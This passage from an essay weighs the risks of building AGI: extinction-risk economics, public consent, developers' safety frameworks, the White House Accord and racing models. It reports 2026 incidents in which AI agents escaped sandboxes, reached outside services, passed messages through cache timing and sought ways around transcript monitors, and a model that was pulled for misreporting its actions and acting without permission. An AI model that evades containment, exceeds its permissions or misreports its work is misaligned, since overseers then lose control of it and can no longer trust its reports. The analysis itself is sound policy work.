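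Counting future generations changes the answer far more than any of this. Häggström cites an estimate by Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. If each of them counts as much as someone alive today, a year's delay that causes 62 million deaths is justified if it cuts the risk of extinction by about six in a billion. Häggström now thinks that arguments about the distant future are an impractical detour, since the danger to people alive today is reason enough to act.

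Finally, delay can create risks of its own. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical model of when an AI laboratory should pause, separates the danger of making systems more capable from the danger of existing systems. A pause stops the first but not the second. A month's pause is therefore worthwhile only if what researchers learn during it reduces later danger by more than the month adds. If a year's delay added 0.1 percentage points of risk, the reduction needed to justify it would rise from 0.76 to 0.86 percentage points.

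### How much is extra wealth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest model, AI makes everyone 10 per cent richer each year but also carries a fixed annual risk of killing everyone. A typical American values a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1 per cent risk of extinction is therefore equivalent to losing 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent gain, so people should go ahead. At a 2 per cent risk, the equivalent loss is 12 per cent, and they should stop immediately.

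Jones chose these risks only as illustrations, and he concludes that the answer flips easily. Even at a risk of 1 per cent a year, people should not run the AI for ever, because life becomes more valuable to them as they get richer. How soon they should stop depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to them, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma).

If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar, and people should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter, and people should stop after four and a half years, 57 per cent richer, having accepted a 4 per cent risk of extinction.

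The difference is so large because, when γ is 2, there is a limit to how much money can improve a life. On Jones's figures, infinite wealth would make an average American's life only about a sixth better.

In a second model, Jones has society decide once whether to adopt AI. If it does, everyone may die immediately. If they survive, they get richer and may also live twice as long because AI halves the death rate. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

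| γ | 10% growth, same lifespan | 10% growth, doubled lifespan | Infinite wealth, same lifespan | Infinite wealth, doubled lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

For anyone with a γ of 2 or more, doubling people's lifespans justifies far more risk than making them infinitely rich. Medicine adds the same thing that extinction takes away, years of life, so its benefits don't shrink in value the way extra money does. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends much more on cures than on economic growth.

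Growiec and Prettner are more cautious, finding that a planner acting for humanity might refuse to develop such AI if the risk could not be eliminated. They find that only unlimited benefits from wealth would change this. Jones's table suggests that longer lives could also change it, because his planner accepts a risk above 25 per cent with a γ of 2 or 3 if people live twice as long.

A more serious objection is that Jones compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, though he acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety work lowers the risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP every year on reducing the risk would be worthwhile in most of the cases it considers, even giving no weight to future generations. The benefits of AGI therefore don't justify a risk that developers could have reduced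 at a reasonable price, even if they justify some risk.

In Jones's model, giving future generations more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. If AI brings infinite wealth but does not lengthen lives, the extra weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent when γ is 2. If AI also doubles lifespans, the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent. This is because Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster for ever, and the extra people count as a benefit.

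But this result assumes that if society turns down the gamble, it will never halve the death rate in any other way. If it could halve the rate a century later with safer AI, or without AI, people who cared about the distant future would have a strong reason to wait.

### Is building superintelligence like risky surgery?

Bostrom did more than almost anyone to popularise the idea that superintelligence could end humanity, so his 2026 paper surprised many readers. He compares building it to heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die within months, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics often do. The operation may kill her, but if it succeeds she gains many healthy years. He argues that everyone alive is in a similar position, because without radically better medicine they will all eventually die.

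His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it immediately, with a chance x of killing everyone, raises average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

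Few people would accept those odds. Bostrom then considers more realistic models in which waiting makes the launch safer. In his basic timing model, if safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, it is best to launch immediately when the risk starts at 5 per cent. The best wait is eight months when the risk starts at 20 per cent, and more than nine years when it starts at 50 per cent.

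He then allows for people caring less about distant years, gaining less from each extra year, and enjoying life more after AGI. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the best wait at 8.4 years in the 50 per cent case, after which people should accept the remaining risk of about 21 per cent.

Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once developers have a working AGI to study. In most of his later models, the best course is therefore to move quickly until AGI is available, then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A developer can't use this argument to defend a race in which it couldn't pause once it had AGI.

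The exact lengths of these pauses are less informative than they look, because the recurring answers of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years are the points at which Bostrom assumes safety progress slows down.

His basic timing model also makes waiting look more harmful than it is. To give people 40 years of life on average, he assumes that 2.5 per cent of them die every year, whatever their age. In a population of 8.2 billion, that would be about 560,000 deaths a day, more than three times the 170,000 he cites. In reality, the deaths come later, as people age. If a tenth of the risk is removed each year, waiting is better under his formula only when the risk is above about 19 per cent. With today's death rate, that threshold falls to about 6 per cent, so at a risk of 10 per cent some delay would be better than an immediate launch.

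The most common objection is that Bostrom considers only people who are already alive, which philosophers call a *person-affecting* view. He left future generations for later work, though his earlier writing had made them central. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the new paper reckless for this reason and accuses Bostrom of protecting himself with a disclaimer while the paper encourages a rush. He adds that people care about more than their own lifespans, and he thinks most would find it absurd to be asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in return for living to 1,000.

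In a discussion under *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that working out what each moral view implies is worthwhile. He also argued that governments come closer to serving existing citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. That is true of most public spending, but someone can care less about future people than about her neighbours and still care a great deal whether future people exist.

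The person-affecting view also obscures the difference between many deaths and extinction. Bostrom notes that his risk figure could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, his simplest model would favour a launch certain to kill 96 per cent of people if the survivors lived for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call that monstrous. A 96 per cent chance of killing everyone is arguably worse, since it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild. This is a good reason to accept Bostrom's own caveat that his analysis does not by itself support any policy.

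Other commenters objected that a badly aligned or tyrannical superintelligence might do worse than kill people, and that medicine might extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer.

### Who would gain, and who has agreed?

Unlike the heart patient, who chooses her own operation, a company that launches a dangerous AGI chooses for everyone, including healthy people, children and those who would have refused.

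People would also have different reasons to accept the risk. On Bostrom's simplest calculation, if AGI would add 20 years to each person's life, a 75-year-old with ten years left should accept a risk of up to 67 per cent, while a 20-year-old with sixty years left should accept only up to 25 per cent. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want AGI sooner than people who are young and comfortable. Jones similarly finds that poor people have more reason to take the risk, because extra income is worth more to them.

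This is a serious reply to well-off critics who would be content to wait. But it assumes that the benefits would reach the poor, and Bostrom leaves out most questions about distribution. He acknowledges that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others, and that people who take part in a successful launch might gain "disproportionate profits and glory". A farmer in Malawi would die in an extinction just as a shareholder in California would, but has no promise of receiving the medicine.

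The people making the decision may also be unusually willing to take risks. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that humanity might rationally accept an AI risk of a few per cent to escape other dangers, and that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept an even higher one.

Häggström earlier proposed collective consent through elections. In his reply to Bostrom, he asks more specifically for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, which no institution could easily collect. Using a chatbot does not amount to consent, because giving it up would not protect anyone from a catastrophe.

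Opinion polls are a poor substitute for consent, but they give some idea of whether people would agree to the risk. The Pew Research Center, Gallup and the Future of Life Institute asked relevant questions in 2025.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 | 5,023 US adults | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more excited or more concerned? | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited, 38% equally both |
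| Pew, spring 2025 | Adults in 25 countries | The same | Median: 34% more concerned, 16% more excited, 42% equally both |
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules? | 80% rules, 9% speed |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | How should the development of superhuman AI proceed? | 64% not until proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% fast and unregulated |

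Gallup's question is the most useful because it includes a downside, although a slower AI industry is a much milder downside than a delayed cure for cancer. The Future of Life Institute asked most directly about superhuman AI, but it campaigns on the issue. Its 64 per cent figure also combines people who would allow superhuman AI once it is safe with people who would never allow it. Pew's questions are about everyday AI and have little to do with extinction.

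The pollsters did not ask people to weigh a stated risk of extinction against longer lives, so these polls cannot show that the public has rejected Bostrom's bargain. They also predate the Hugging Face break-in and the release of GPT-6 Astra. But they do not support any developer's claim that the public has agreed to a race. Outside the United States, opinion was less hostile but far from enthusiastic.

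### Who has to prove what?

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), they would lift the ban only once scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported going ahead. The signatories, like Häggström, thus put the burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence.

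In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, David Klotz (2026) reaches a similar conclusion through biology. He doubts that general intelligence helps a species survive. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without it, while humans have existed for about 300,000 and already endanger themselves. He therefore argues for a duty of caution, even towards well-aligned AGI. Horseshoe crabs are weak evidence about what AGI would do for people, most of whom value more than the survival of their species. But Klotz is right that developers shouldn't assume more intelligence is beneficial.

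Bostrom answers that doing nothing isn't safe either, so critics should have to justify delay just as developers have to justify haste. This argument is fair when governments compare policies, because a ban on AGI could lead to deaths. It is less convincing as a defence of a company, which chooses to create the danger, profits if things go well and holds most of the evidence about its own systems.

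Medicine faces a similar conflict. Drug companies must show that a drug is safe and effective enough before they sell it, even though some patients die waiting for it. Regulators accept some side effects, and they accept greater dangers in a drug for a fatal illness. By the same standard, an AGI developer would have to show before launch that the remaining risk was small enough for the expected benefit, and that waiting longer would not reduce it enough to justify the delay.

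### Would never building AGI be a disaster?

Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. Both statements can be true, but the first means that humanity ends, while the second means that each person alive today eventually dies, as people always have, and their children and grandchildren carry on.

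That second future could still be much worse than it needed to be. If AGI could safely cure most diseases, never building it would mean tens of millions of avoidable deaths a year, as long as nobody found the cures another way. AGI might also protect people from engineered pandemics or nuclear war. Häggström reports that Aaronson would accept a 2 per cent risk of extinction from AI because of this hope. The argument works only if those other dangers are large and AGI would reduce them more than it added to them.

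But progress could continue without AGI. Klotz notes that average lifespans have risen from roughly 30 years before agriculture to more than 70 today, all without AGI. The United States largely stopped ordering new nuclear power stations after the 1970s, and its economy kept growing, though it burned more coal than it might have and people died from the pollution. A world that gave up AGI could also keep growing while suffering real losses that few people noticed.

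Almost nobody has to choose between AGI now and no AGI ever. A society that waits five years can still decide to build it, but extinction can't be undone. Bostrom worries that a pause could become permanent, and compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each generation of officials might find a reason to wait a little longer. Governments could guard against this by setting an end date for any pause or stating in advance what evidence would end it.

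## Are the developers' precautions adequate?

Whether AI companies are being reckless depends on the precautions they take as well as on the size of the risk. Most of them have published rules for themselves, and events in 2026 brought several of those rules into use.

### How a safety framework works

A *frontier safety framework* is a company's own policy for handling models that could cause a catastrophe. It relies on *capability thresholds*, which describe dangerous abilities that a model might develop, such as helping someone with an ordinary science degree make a biological weapon. The company tests its models against each threshold, and a model that reaches one needs stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose policies contain such thresholds, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

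OpenAI sets two levels of capability in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and the company must have safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, and the company must also have safeguards while developing it. The requirement during development matters more for loss of control, because agents can do damage before anyone releases them, as they did at Hugging Face. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

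The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is the ninth since 2023 and the fifth in 2026. It has four thresholds.

| What a model could do | What Anthropic plans, whatever its rivals do |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Filter dangerous requests, control who has access, protect the model against theft |
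| Replace the scarce experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and advise governments on early detection |
| Sabotage organisations that rely on it, raising the odds of a later global catastrophe | Publish its assessment of the model's abilities, tendencies and risks, and of its own monitoring |
| Automate or dramatically speed up research, above all AI research | Log all critical development work and search the logs for trouble, test alignment, pursue ambitious security research, publish reports with outside review |

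Alongside these plans, Anthropic lists tougher measures that it thinks the whole industry should take. At the fourth threshold, for example, a developer should have a strong argument that its models do not have dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these measures on its own.

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It then dropped its pledge to pause and gave competition as part of the reason, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported.

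California law gives these documents some force. Large developers must publish their frameworks and can be liable for up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The law also gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because a promise to do whatever is "appropriate" is hard to break.

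### How Anthropic met its own threshold

Anthropic considers the fourth threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. The second condition is met only if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend looks likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

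Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. Suppose a developer normally triples both its compute and the efficiency of its algorithms in a year, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain in a year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on the models it had in mid-July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. But METR thought the models could plausibly have crossed the automated R&D threshold already, and that the report had understated the acceleration of R&D.

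By the time METR published its review in November, Anthropic was preparing to go public and had to describe its risks to investors. In an amended filing, it said it might soon meet the threshold for AI self-improvement. It also acknowledged that it had not always noticed past accelerations immediately, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. Zvi reported that Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' findings and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

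On November 10 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet it alone. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

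I think Anthropic deserves some credit for caution. The measured speed-up was close to double, and although the data could not settle whether progress had really doubled, Anthropic assumed that it had. But if the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold, Anthropic made that decision almost four months late, and at double speed four months brings as much progress as eight used to.

The determination triggered the plans in the table's last row and required outside review of any heavily redacted risk report on models past this threshold, but it did not require Anthropic to stop development. Anthropic promises to delay development if it has, or will soon have, such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic could argue strongly that catastrophic risk was contained. Anthropic is unlikely to have such evidence about competitors,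 because OpenAI is openly trying to automate AI research. Three weeks after the determination, Anthropic announced that it would voluntarily delay its next big training run.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer have the final word on its risk reports and on what it develops as a result. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* identifies the officer as Sam McCandlish, so both are founders of a company about to go public. The board and a separate trust receive the reports afterwards. Anthropic needs their approval only when its case for going ahead depends heavily on the danger that other developers' models already pose. The trust can also demand an outside review and must approve the reviewer. At OpenAI, too, the company's leaders decide. The leaders of both companies may decide well, but they gain financially from finding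 the danger acceptable.

### OpenAI's pauses

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have Critical hacking ability. The company was already repairing the research systems that its agents had escaped from in July. It halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and held its largest planned run for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

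OpenAI also tightened its monitoring, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. It expected staff to pause the activity if they could not confirm within another 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. The monitoring added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

OpenAI's precautions worked poorly in September. A research model found a gap in its sandbox's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this and a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

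OpenAI had its own AI agents attack its training environments. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that the agents found weaknesses in almost all the services that still had limited internet connections for purposes such as logging. The agents also broke out of the virtual machines meant to isolate them. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reported that they found a way to send each other messages by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load.

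OpenAI fixed the faults and resumed training, giving its agents a stored copy of web pages instead of live internet access. It deserves credit for searching so hard and publishing what it found. But the search came two months after the Hugging Face break-in, and in the meantime OpenAI had kept training in environments with holes that its own agents could find.

OpenAI also built a system called Control Room, which can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The software that runs a model has to check with Control Room before it generates anything, so stopping a job doesn't require the job to respond to a stop command. If Control Room fails, output stops too, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. This removes one cause of the September delay, but it doesn't help while people are still deciding whether to stop a run.

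Around the end of September, OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to act without permission. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the interview and praises the decision. Altman described the decision as the normal course of business, since users would not have liked the model. Either way, OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to sell.

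OpenAI had been less hesitant with GPT-6 Astra, which it released on September 3. That same day, its chief scientist, Pachocki, said that models' abilities were becoming harder to understand. Three days later he wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) discusses his warning alongside the launch.

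The two are not strictly inconsistent, because Pachocki was writing about how fast to build later models, and OpenAI could believe this one was safe enough to sell. But within a month the next version turned out to be worse aligned, so good test results for one model are weak evidence about its successor. A company that finds its models harder to understand should want a wider margin of safety before each release, and OpenAI has not shown that Astra had one.

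### What would a safety case have to prove?

OpenAI now wants to justify its training runs in advance. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about using them for frontier AI as at an early stage.

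In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and again before public release.

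Developers usually rely on one or more of three arguments described by Stelling and colleagues: that the model cannot do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, and that it is unlikely to try.

It was enough to argue that early chatbots were unable to cause serious harm, but OpenAI can hardly say this of a model that may have Critical hacking skills. Nor can it yet argue that such a model is unlikely to try, since OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research. The remaining argument is that safeguards will prevent harm. OpenAI uses several layers of them, so a model that escapes its sandbox should still face monitoring and an isolated network. This is sensible, but it means the case for training more capable models depends heavily on containment measures that OpenAI's own agents were breaking out of in September.

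### Outsiders inside the companies

A safety case is more convincing if someone other than its author checks it. In September Amodei proposed that AI companies host *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. They could examine unreleased models and internal records instead of relying on what the company chose to publish. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals and has begun working with such evaluators.

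METR's separate investigation of Anthropic, which began earlier, gives an idea of what such access can achieve. METR publicly disagreed with part of Anthropic's risk assessment, which few outsiders could have done with any authority. NDTV reported that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access and computing credits.

The arrangement still depends on the company's goodwill. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic could remove non-public information from METR's findings before publication. According to ETV Bharat, McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. A government inspector could at least show the evidence to other officials.

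OpenAI has also allowed outside review. In October METR reported finding gaps in the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring.

That month OpenAI also announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The Associated Press reported that the three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak says that talking to METR was his job, and that the company told him the problem was how he had done it.

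Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the investigation. A company can reasonably dismiss people who leak its secrets, but it can also use a confidentiality rule to punish people for speaking frankly. The three wrote that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals might have discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. If so, the messages did harm even if the dismissals were fair, because monitoring and outside evaluation both depend on employees who are willing to report bad news.

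Anthropic promises to protect staff who report violations of its policy and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. Those promises might not have helped in a dispute like OpenAI's, which is about confidential information.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the other signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

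1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

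The accord is useful partly because it covers Google, Meta and xAI, whose precautions have attracted less outside scrutiny in 2026 than OpenAI's and Anthropic's. All of the companies have reason to want better controls. Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models accessing other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident.

But the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. An auditor who found that a company's controls had failed could report this to the board, but the accord gives no regulator the power to halt a training run. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord states that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

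### How outsiders grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the best-known attempt to compare the companies. For the July 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts graded seven developers on 33 indicators in six areas, using public information and companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. xAI and Meta each received a D, and the Chinese developers Zhipu and DeepSeek each received an F.

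In the survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies whether they had a plan for keeping AGI controllable, safe and beneficial. Zhipu answered that it had an internal plan but preferred not to release it because its models had not yet reached AGI. That is an odd reason, since such a plan is most useful before a company reaches AGI.

The index may be biased, because the institute campaigns for limits on AI and chooses both the indicators and the experts. The grades also predate the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's pauses and the accord, so they are a poor guide to the companies' current conduct.

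A more detailed assessment from late 2025 supports this picture. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on managing AI risks, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51 per cent, so the companies could have done much better even without new research.

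Most of the frameworks contained almost nothing about finding dangers nobody had yet thought of. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic documented anything like an executive in charge of risk. The accord's second, third and fourth layers would address some of these governance gaps if the companies put them into practice.

SaferAI graded companies' written commitments, which can be weaker or stronger than their conduct. OpenAI would have earned few marks for its pauses, and a company could score well for promises it later ignored. Safety advocates chose the criteria, and companies might fairly object that rules for a mature industry are a poor fit for a new one.

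### Could developers prove that the risk is below a limit?

Before an airliner can carry passengers, its maker has to convince a regulator that it is safe. Under US and European certification guidance, a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

Nobody can establish such a figure by test flights alone. If a failure never occurs in n independent trials, one can be about 95 per cent confident that its probability is below 3/n per trial. Showing that failures occur no more than once in a billion hours would therefore take about three billion hours without one. Engineers instead analyse the aircraft as a set of parts whose failure rates they know. Suppose the aircraft would crash only if two independent systems both failed. If each fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance of losing both in the same hour is about one in ten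 billion.

An AI developer might try the same calculation. Suppose a sandbox fails in one run in a thousand and the monitor misses one escape in a thousand. If these failures are independent, an agent escapes unnoticed about once in a million runs. But an agent skilled enough to escape may also be skilled enough to avoid notice, and in July the agents were looking for ways around a check on their transcripts. If every agent that escaped could also evade the monitor, an agent would escape unnoticed once in a thousand runs.

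Testing is difficult because a model may behave better when it recognises a test, and each new model would need its own trials. OpenAI could probably complete three million trial runs, though, since it runs tens of thousands of agents.

Nuclear regulators also put numbers on risk, but Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, explains that their job is easier because they study a limited set of accidents that could damage a reactor's core and release radioactivity. The possible harms from AI are much broader and vaguer, and in 2024 there were no examples of the most dangerous systems to study. Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, thought mature risk management could take decades. He recommended that companies adopt rough safety policies quickly and keep improving them, as they do with their products.

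The incidents of 2026 have supplied some of the missing evidence, and OpenAI has improved its safeguards much as Karnofsky suggested. Aviation also developed this way. The Wright brothers could not have shown that their aeroplane would crash less than once in a billion hours. But an early crash killed only a few people, who had chosen to fly. OpenAI made most of its changes after something had gone wrong, which is a reasonable way to learn only if every failure is small enough to recover from.

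On present evidence, no developer could meet a risk limit like aviation's for a system much more capable than people. Hubinger has said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, and nobody can calculate a plan's chance of failure until the plan exists. For current models, developers can offer a weaker demonstration of safety. METR, which had access to Anthropic's private data, agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low but did not quantify it.

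Requiring developers to demonstrate safety would therefore allow some development now but forbid some later development unless research caught up. The companies have partly accepted this principle. Anthropic says outside bodies would ideally decide whether a developer's safety arguments are good enough. OpenAI proposes that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Neither company has yet given anyone outside it the power to refuse approval.

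AI developers could immediately state the highest chance of a catastrophe they would accept, even if they cannot calculate the actual chance. The public could then judge whether that figure is tolerable. Airliner designers know what level of risk they have to stay below, but all twelve companies in SaferAI's assessment scored under 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. The companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

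## Does competition excuse a developer that continues?

Developers who admit that their precautions fall short can still argue that if they stopped, someone less careful would build AGI. Anthropic used this defence in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, the company argued that risk depends on what every frontier developer does. It said that if it slowed down to add safeguards and the others didn't, less responsible companies could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. In July, employees of several developers wrote in an open letter, discussed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that each company is under strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

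The defence combines the factual claim that rivals would do the same thing anyway with the moral claim that nobody is to blame for a harm that would have happened regardless.

### Why a race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that can gain speed by taking fewer precautions. The model gives each of n teams a random skill level between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

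A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it is now more likely, by ε, to cause a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s × e/μ = 1/n, which gives

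s = μ/(e × n),

up to a maximum of 1. At that level no team can do better by changing its own precautions. More teams or more hostility mean less safety. If μ is 1, the chance of disaster is as follows.

| Number of teams | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | 60% | 80% |

The danger falls as μ rises, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners.

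The race becomes more dangerous as teams learn more about their own and each other's skill. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows anyone's skill, 33 per cent if each team knows only its own, and 42 per cent if every team knows everyone's. A leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. AI companies learn a good deal about one another from benchmarks and product launches, so they are probably closer to the case in which every team knows everyone's skill. But this is no reason to keep quiet about safety, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can hinder trust.

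Adding teams doesn't always increase the danger. When each team knows only its own skill, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 6, the chance of disaster is about 2 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five.

These percentages describe the model and are not estimates of the real danger. Its teams choose once, cannot make agreements and learn nothing from one another's work, while real companies face customers, courts and employees who may punish carelessness. The model is still useful for showing that a team can sincerely want to avoid a disaster and still choose to risk one.

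### A worked example with two companies

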